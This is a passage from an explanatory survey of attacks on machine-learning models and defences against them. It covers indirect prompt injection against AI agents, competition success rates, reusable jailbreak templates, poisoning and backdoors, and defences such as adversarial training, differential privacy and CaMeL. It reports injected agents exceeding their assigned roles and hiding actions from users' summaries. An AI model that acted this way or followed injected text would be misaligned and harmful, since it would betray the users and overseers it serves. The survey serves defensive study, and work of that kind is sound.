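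Systems of several agents have further weaknesses. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, points out that an injected instruction can travel in messages between agents, where a filter on outside input would not catch it. An agent with few permissions may also get one with more permissions to act for it. In a test system of six agents, instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in 43 percent of attempts. Four of the six agents could exceed their assigned role in at least one way, despite safeguards in their system prompts. This was a single system, so the rates may be very different elsewhere.

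In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) invited public comments on securing agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. It received more than 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. The request also covered models that pursue the wrong objective without having been attacked, a problem outside adversarial machine learning.

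In May, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports that commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats and that these concerns are a barrier to adoption. They also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. People who worry about agents are more likely to answer such a request, so this agreement is evidence of concern among specialists but not of how often attacks happen.

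### How often attacks on agents succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured this vulnerability and offered $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

They built 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In each one, participants could write text in a single place that an attacker might control, such as an email or a comment in a code file. They tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action, and in nearly every scenario they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. In one, participants had to write a fake marketing email that made an assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and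 leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a separate judge scored the final answer.

The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 percent. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8 percent for agents using tools, 3.1 percent for those operating a computer and 2.5 percent for those writing software. A model's family, and presumably how its developer had trained it, mattered more than its capability, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

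A rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt would give an attacker a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In practice, they are not independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. After about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, participants had succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

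An attacker can also reuse a text that works. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template, which described the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message. Participants could see the conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for and could watch the agent respond, while a real attacker usually has to guess. But "upper bound" is too strong, because an attacker with more time or skill might do better. The rates also count attempts that participants didn't submit for judging as failures. Of the 67,634 attempts they did submit, 12.8 percent succeeded.

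*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for direct ones. These averages can't be shares of all attempts, because only about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded overall, so they aren't comparable with the 2026 rates. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is more informative, although the two kinds may not have faced equally difficult tasks.

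#### Figures for newer models

The gap also appears in OpenAI's figures of 7 October 2026 for GPT-6 Sol. According to Cross, the model resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, so about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35.

Anthropic's results come from its system cards, the reports that developers publish on how they tested a model. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's summary of the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41 percent on coding tasks for attacks that adapted to the model, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan.

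*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Anthropic's account and Simula's may both be right, because they may compare Mythos 5 with different models. Anthropic's own summary placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use tests, so it improved on only one of them. A September review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, found that resistance to indirect injection had improved again in the next version.

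These figures show that indirect injection still sometimes worked on leading models in 2026. They do not show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer, because each company chose its own attacks and tasks. A low success rate is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can send the same email to a million people. If one in 35 of their assistants followed the instructions, the attack would succeed more than 28,000 times.

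### Does misuse enablement belong in the field?

Unlike an indirect injection that leaks a user's document, a jailbreak may have no obvious victim. Suppose a customer gets a chatbot to explain how to break into a computer, though its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The attacker is the system's own user, the chatbot works normally for everyone else, and no private data leaks. NIST still counts this as an attack, under misuse enablement.

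One argument against including jailbreaking is that adversarial machine learning is about protecting learning systems, while any harm from a jailbreak happens outside the system. It might be better to treat a customer's jailbreak as a breach of the terms of service, or as a crime if they use the answer to commit one. This argument is strongest for fine-tuning. NIST's definition concerns restrictions imposed by the system's owner. Somebody who downloads an open model and retrains it on their own computer could reasonably claim to own the resulting system, so it is hard to say whose security they have violated.

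Another objection is that the right output depends on the developer's policy. The carmaker's views don't change what counts as a stop sign, but no similar fact settles whether a model should explain a software flaw. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. The same answer about a software flaw could therefore be a successful jailbreak of Fable and a permitted response from Mythos. A developer could also lower its jailbreak rate by restricting less.

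The main argument for including misuse enablement is that it uses the same methods as other attacks. The gradient search used to find jailbreaks is a version of the one used to make an image classifier mislabel a picture as a gibbon, and a jailbreak typed by a user can also work when a third party hides it in a web page. Excluding jailbreaks would split the study of one technique according to who supplied the text.

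The objections to counting jailbreaks as attacks would also exclude cases that clearly belong to the field. Someone who extracts private training data from a chatbot is usually its user too. Spam filtering, with which the field began, also depends on policy, because people disagree about which emails are junk and the provider has to decide which to block. SEI argued in 2020 that security always depends on a policy.

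The case for inclusion is therefore stronger, as long as "misuse enablement" keeps its narrow meaning of getting round a technical restriction. Someone who asks a plain question and gets a dangerous answer has not got round anything, because the developer's safeguards did not cover the question. A successful jailbreak may also do no harm, for example if the answer is in any library. Jailbreak rates measure how well a developer's restrictions hold, so estimating the danger requires separate evidence about what people can do with the answers.

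## How are defences categorised, and how does each kind work?

A defence is any measure that prevents an attack or limits its effect. Defences can be sorted by the stage of the attack they counter and how much assurance they give.

In NIST's 2019 draft, Tabassi and colleagues sorted defences by the stage of the attack they counter. Against attacks on training, they listed encrypting the data, removing harmful examples, and robust statistics, which limits how far a few bad examples can pull the model. Against attacks on a deployed model, they listed changes that make it less sensitive to small alterations of its input. They also listed differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, which lets a model process data without decrypting it. The defender often has to act before the attack stage. For example, a carmaker that wants its camera to recognise stop signs with stickers on them has to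 prepare while training the classifier.

Defences can also be grouped by assurance. Empirical defences have withstood the attacks people tried on them, while certified defences come with a proof covering every attack in a stated class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that testing an empirical defence shows at most that a specific attack failed. Later attacks have broken many of these defences. A proof rules out successful attacks only within its stated class. For example, a spam filter certified against the addition of any two words may still fail when words are replaced with synonyms.

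| Defence | Attack it counters | Stage of the attack | When the defender acts | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Deployment | Training | Empirical |
| Randomised smoothing | Evasion | Deployment | Training and every use | Certified |
| Formal verification | Evasion | Deployment | After training | Certified |
| Data filtering | Poisoning | Training | Before training | Empirical |
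| Partition-and-vote training | Poisoning | Training | Training and every use | Certified |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference and reconstruction | Deployment | Training | Certified, if ε is small |
| Trained instruction priority | Prompt injection | Deployment | Training | Empirical |
| Input and output classifiers | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Deployment | Every use | Empirical |
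| CaMeL and similar designs | Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | System design and every use | Enforced by ordinary software, for actions its rules cover |

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it trains and teaching it the right answers. It is the usual way to pursue the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and repeated this loop:

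1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using the network's current parameters. They took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.
3. Keep the correct label on each altered image, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.
5. Move on to the next batch and attack again, because the new parameters have different weaknesses.

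Danskin's theorem justifies training on the attacked images. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the worst allowed change, a small step against the gradient computed on the changed image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in experiments.

The finished network classified 87.3 percent of ordinary test images correctly and 45.8 percent under a 20-step attack that used the network's parameters. An ordinary network typically gets almost none right under such an attack.

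The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues used the one-step fast gradient sign method with the same budget, the network learned to handle that method's narrow range of changes but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large enough, since some small ones gave every image the same label.

The strength of the attack used in training matters for text too. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports on spam classifiers built from the Pythia language models. Training against a gradient-guided search for misleading tokens cut an attack's success rate to the target of 10 percent, and larger models needed less extra computation relative to their original training. Training against randomly chosen tokens did not reach that target at any model size.

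#### What it costs

Every step of the attack requires another pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics processor.

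*Adversarial Training for Free!* describes a method that needs less computation. One pass can calculate the gradients for both the parameters and the image, so it can serve both the training and the attack. The method trains on each batch several times in a row to let the attack build up, and goes through the whole dataset fewer times to compensate. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that this still took more than 10 hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for the much larger ImageNet, compared with minutes and hours for ordinary training.

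One-step training takes even less computation, but its results can be erratic. *SORA* (2026) compares a new one-step method with an older one on a set of medical images. Under a standard group of attacks, the network trained with the older method classified 1.9 percent of the images correctly, compared with 35.5 percent for the new method. The gap on ordinary images was only ten percentage points, so a developer who tested only those could easily miss the older method's failure under attack.

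#### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public benchmark, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 models that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The best one classified 75.28 percent of images correctly under attack. All 98 date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have done better.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues built that model in *MeanSparse* (2024). They took an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent and modified it to suppress small variations of its internal values around their averages. These variations contribute little to ordinary accuracy but carry much of an attack's effect. The same method reached a robust accuracy of 62.12 percent on ImageNet.

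The starting network was probably the one Bartoldson and colleagues built, since the two have the same architecture and nearly the same score. They trained theirs on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From the trend across many smaller models, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent regardless of computing power. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

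In a small test, people also labelled only about 90 percent of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed about one in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some of the remaining errors are therefore faults in the test. The gap between 75 and 90 percent is still large for such a simple set of photographs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for one input at a time. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proposed it, and Cohen and colleagues proved the best guarantee possible without further assumptions about the classifier. The method turns any classifier into a smoothed one:

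1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Suppose the classifier gives the most common label with probability *p*_A and the runner-up with probability *p*_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every change shorter than

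$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, then *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. A shift that is short compared with σ leaves most of the cloud where it was, so the proportions of the labels can't change much. In the worst case, all the copies that the classifier gets wrong lie in the direction of the shift. Even then, a change of length ‖δ‖ lowers the probability of the top label only to

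$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

For a change of length 0.64, this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28), which is one half. Any shorter change leaves the top label with a majority. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

Length here is the straight-line measure that Szegedy and colleagues used, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.64 could alter one value by 0.64, or every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by about 0.0017. The change that made the classifier label the panda a gibbon altered every value by 0.007, so its length is about 2.7. This certificate would not cover that change, even though no person could see it.

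More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, they certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images, within 1.0 for 37 percent, and within 3.0 for 12 percent. Vassilev and colleagues describe a later improvement that uses a separate model to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image.

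Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, accepting a 0.1 percent chance that the certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, while getting a label without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The sample size also limits the certified radius, which is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

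When no label is clearly ahead, the procedure gives no answer. An attacker can exploit this by seeking a change that makes the vote close, which blocks the answer without causing a wrong one. For a camera in a moving car, a missing answer could also be dangerous.

### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that a particular network gives the same answer for every allowed change to an input. This is easy for a linear model. In the four-word spam filter, checking the worst single word proves that adding just one word cannot get the message that scores 3.5 past the filter. If two added words are allowed, checking the worst pair finds the attack that succeeds.

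Deep networks are much harder to verify because many of their units switch on or off depending on the input, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. Exact methods use solvers that search these combinations and eventually find an attack or prove that none exists. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

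Conservative methods are faster. Many of them go through the network layer by layer and calculate the range that each value could take. These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units both output *x*, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the separate ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate, so a conservative method may fail to certify an input whose classification no attack could change.

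A correct formal verification proof holds with certainty for the network itself. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee with very high probability and requires many runs for each input. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed poor scalability, heavy computation and the limited range of supported operations as obstacles to verification. Verification therefore suits small networks with a narrow task better than large image classifiers.

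### Filtering and voting against poisoned data

Data filtering is meant to remove poisoned examples before training. An early method from Blaine Nelson and colleagues trains a model with and without each example, and discards the example if including it lowers accuracy. Other methods look for outliers, or group examples by a network's internal representations and check whether any group looks suspicious.

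Accuracy testing can catch the messages that gave "meeting" a positive weight, because they made the spam filter block ordinary mail. It would miss the "zorvex" messages, because they don't affect ordinary mail.

Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. They also describe methods for examining the finished model, such as searching for a small pattern that reliably changes its answers. Most of these methods assume a fixed trigger, like the yellow sticker. Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. For example, if every training example with a yellow sticker links it to a speed limit, a classifier has no basis for treating the sticker as irrelevant.

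#### Limiting each example to one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid having to identify the poison. Their method limits how much any one example can affect:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each training example to one of *k* parts. For images, they added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by *k*.
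2. A separate model trains on each part.
3. To classify an input, all *k* models vote, and the label with the most votes wins.

The part of the training set an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so planting one cannot move the others. Levine and Feizi also sorted the examples before training and fixed all random choices, so a model trained on an unchanged part comes out exactly the same. One planted example can therefore change only one model and its vote.

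If the winning label has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result is safe against any number of added or removed examples up to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

with an adjustment of at most one for ties. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300. Each planted example can at most take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 199 planted examples, the vote is at worst 501 to 499. The result therefore withstands about 200 planted examples. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in different parts, so the same vote withstands only about 100 alterations.

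The method would easily stop the "zorvex" attack, because ten planted messages can affect at most ten of the 1,000 filters. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms that the guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which is less of a problem for simple tasks. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted examples. The number fell to 20 for German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the method is close to the best possible if the conjecture in its title is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

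The guarantees improve if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. With this version, half of the traffic signs were safe against 176 false labels.

Training hundreds of separate models is feasible for small classifiers but not for large language models, whose developers can afford few full training runs. Voting is also awkward when the output is a paragraph rather than a label. Developers have to rely on filtering, control over their data sources, and later training to defend against the 250-document attack of Souly and colleagues.

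### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one record. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget, and smaller values give more privacy. If ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with a person's record as without it. The probabilities come from random choices in the procedure, so a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data can't satisfy the definition unless it ignores the data.

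For example, suppose the company whose two average salaries gave away one employee's pay had added random errors of around £1,000 to each average. Anyone repeating the calculation would multiply those errors by ten and nine, so their estimate of the employee's pay would typically be off by about £13,000. The published averages would still be close to the true ones.

#### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

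Martín Abadi and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in 2016. Their method changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of records, and compute the gradient for each record separately.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed length *C* if it is longer.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to *C*.
4. Divide by the batch size *B* and use the result to adjust the parameters.

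In symbols, if *g*ᵢ is the gradient for record *i* and *z* sets the amount of noise, the model trains on

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,z^2C^2I)\right)$$

Clipping prevents an unusual record from having an unusually large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Every training step reveals a little more about the training data, so the software keeps a running total of ε. The method satisfies a slightly weaker definition of differential privacy, which adds a tiny constant to the right-hand side of the inequality.

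The model still learns patterns shared by many patients because their gradients add up, while the noise added for differential privacy does not grow with the number of records. The noise obscures the gradient from the only patient with a rare disease, so the model is less likely to reveal that patient's record, but also less likely to recognise the next case. Tabassi and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as an inherent drawback of the method.

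#### What ε guarantees against membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *S* be all the models for which an attacker would say that a certain record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability of landing in *S* is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}$$

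With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an attacker can identify at most 2.7 percent of members. With ε = 3 the limit is 20 percent, and when ε is above about 4.6 the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer restricts the attacker. The bound holds for every attack, including attacks by someone who knows all the other records. The likelihood-ratio attack that identified 8.4 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent could not have done so against a model with ε below about 4.4.

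The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 population data that states use to redraw electoral districts. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the bound on an attacker's true-positive rate is 330 million percent when the false-positive rate is 1 percent. Any bound above 100 percent has no effect, so this one restricts an attacker only at false-positive rates below one in 330 million, or about one false positive across the whole US population.

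The published tables may still protect some people even when ε is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful. The total ε covers a great many statistics, each with its own noise, and the bound assumes an attacker who combines all of them perfectly. However, with an ε this large, the evidence for privacy has to come from trying real attacks on the data, so the defence is empirical in practice, although it has the mathematical form of a certified one.

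Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because it bounds the influence of every training record, including planted ones. The limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. Ten planted records can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to e^(10ε), which is about 2.7 if ε = 0.1 but about 22,000 if ε = 1.

### Defences for language models

Developers can defend a language model by training it to resist attacks, checking its inputs and outputs, or restricting what the surrounding software will do.

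#### Trained priorities and classifiers

Training a model to prioritise instructions is similar to adversarial training. The developer ranks the sources of text, usually with the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then documents and tool results. The developer then trains the model on examples that include conflicting instructions, such as an email telling the assistant to forward a private file, and rewards it for following the higher-ranked source. As David C warned, this only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong instructions.

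Classifiers are separate models that check the user's messages, the documents an agent reads, or the main model's answers. Checking answers can catch attacks that were hard to recognise in the request. For example, if a user writes a harmful question in a cipher and the model replies in plain English, an output classifier can check the reply. The user may then try to get around the classifier by asking for the reply in cipher too.

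False alarms are a problem because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 emails in a million contain an injection, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless emails. It would flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless emails, and miss five attacks. The classifier is also a learning system, so attackers can look for wording that evades it, as they do with spam filters.

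#### Separating plans from untrusted text

Other designers assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what can happen next. A 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes several such designs, which deliberately prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had earlier proposed one of the basic patterns, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text.

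CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this pattern further. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Priya the document she requested in her last email:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, gets the document's name from it, and sends that document to Priya's address in the contact list.
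2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second model reads it and returns the document's name. This "quarantined" model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules and allows or blocks the action.

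If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, they aren't forwarded, because no line of the program does that. The quarantined model can't add such a line, even if the instruction completely determines its output.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this separation may not be enough, because an attacker can still change the data that goes into a correctly chosen action. For example, the email might make the quarantined model return the name of the company's salary file. The labels prevent this by letting the interpreter refuse to send the file if Priya isn't one of its permitted readers.

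Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents use tools and may encounter injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo.

Defences with less overhead include marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, and giving the agent only the tools it seems to need. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than all three, and predicts that its overhead will fall as models get better at planning and writing code.

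The planning model has to write its program before any model reads the untrusted text, which makes some requests difficult to handle. A user who says "do whatever the plumber's email asks" wants the email to determine the actions, which CaMeL prevents. The protection also depends on the rules. If they are too loose, the interpreter will allow a harmful action, and if they are too strict, it will block useful ones or keep asking the user for permission.

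The design also does not ensure that the assistant's answers are true. An attacker's email can still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, and the interpreter will not block it because the program runs as planned and takes no forbidden action.

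## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

A proof can show that a defence works against the attacks the proof covers. Most defences have no proof, so researchers have to test them by attacking them, which is easy to do badly.

Suppose a spam filter makes no mistakes on 1,000 emails picked at random. Its error rate on such emails is very probably below 0.3 percent, because a worse filter would probably have made at least one mistake. Blocking 1,000 disguised messages from last year's archive doesn't support a similar conclusion about future attacks, because the next spammer will look for a disguise that gets through rather than pick one at random from the archive.

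### Adaptive attacks

Suppose the provider of the four-word filter adds a rule to ignore "meeting" and "thanks" in any message that contains "winner". The disguised message scores 3.5 again, and the filter now blocks every archived copy of it. A spammer who learns about the rule can misspell "winner". The rule no longer applies, the misspelt word scores nothing, and the message passes with a score of 2.0.

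*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and constrained only by the threat model. It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defence, because designs leak and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error.

A defence can work well against some attacks and badly against others. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a defence that completely stopped three kinds of jailbreak. A fourth kind still succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the agent had no defence.

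For image classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy. Computing it exactly is normally impossible for large networks, so researchers try a set of attacks *A* on *n* test images and count the images that survive all of them:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Here *a*(*x*ᵢ) is image *i* after attack *a*, and the bracket equals 1 if the classifier *f* still gives the right label *y*ᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. The formula takes the minimum over attacks because an attacker can choose the best attack for each image. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the average accuracy across the two attacks is 50 percent, but the formula gives zero.

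The result is only an upper limit. A better attack can lower it, and no test can show that a better attack doesn't exist.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, many researchers had found it too hard to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. They simulated an attacker who did not know a detector existed, one who knew its type but not its parameters, and one who knew everything.

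One defence retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5 percent of attacks by someone unaware of the extra class. Carlini and Wagner then used the retrained classifier itself to compute their changes to the images, and every attack succeeded. The changes were on average only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool the original classifier.

Five of the ten methods gave no extra protection against attacks tailored to them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Warren He and colleagues attacked several combinations of weak methods in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) and found that the combinations were not significantly stronger than their individual parts.

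### Gradient masking

Many defences seemed to work because they broke the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness down to a multiple of 16 before the image reaches the classifier. Brightnesses of 100 and 102 both become 96. Because small steps like this don't change the output, the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. A tester might wrongly conclude from the failed attack that the classifier is robust. Lowering the pixel from 100 to 95 makes the defence round it to 80 instead of 96, so a change of 5 becomes a change of 16. The rounding has therefore made some attacks easier, but this test doesn't find them.

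An attacker can get around a rounding step by running the whole defence normally but computing the gradient as if that step weren't there. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but usually good enough to guide the search. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random choices.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that had no proofs but were meant to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. The remaining two defences were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of adversarial training whose inventors had made much weaker claims.

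The defence known as thermometer encoding shows how misleading masking can be. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer, so it has the same kind of jumps as rounding. Its inventors reported 50 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone and 80 percent with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues cut these figures to 0 and 30 percent. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50 percent in the same comparison, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust. The network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

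They also list signs that a test has run into masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the parameters does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- The attack doesn't always succeed even with an unlimited budget, when it could replace the whole image.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples computed on a different network cut accuracy to 67 percent, while a direct attack with full access left it at 80 percent.

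### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, researchers tested their defences more carefully, and guidelines such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explained how. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

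They then used existing techniques to attack thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what had been claimed. Most of the defences gave no protection. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had searched for the wrong thing, so even a perfect search could have missed a successful attack.

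Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show that every defence from those years was broken. They also don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. But the inventors had tried and failed to break their own defences, and outsiders then broke them with simpler attacks. An inventor's own adaptive test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, though it is better than no test.

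### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every defence needs its own attack, comparing defences is slow and depends on who does the testing. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting settings. They found that projected gradient descent often failed for mundane reasons, such as a badly chosen step size or a problem with the loss function.

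A developer can accidentally make a network look robust by training it to be extremely confident. Before a network reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label. If the correct label's score is 110 higher than any other, the other labels have probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸ or less, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the usual loss is then also zero, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot start. Dividing all the scores by 100 would make the gradient usable without changing any of the network's answers.

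Croce and Hein's remedy was a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

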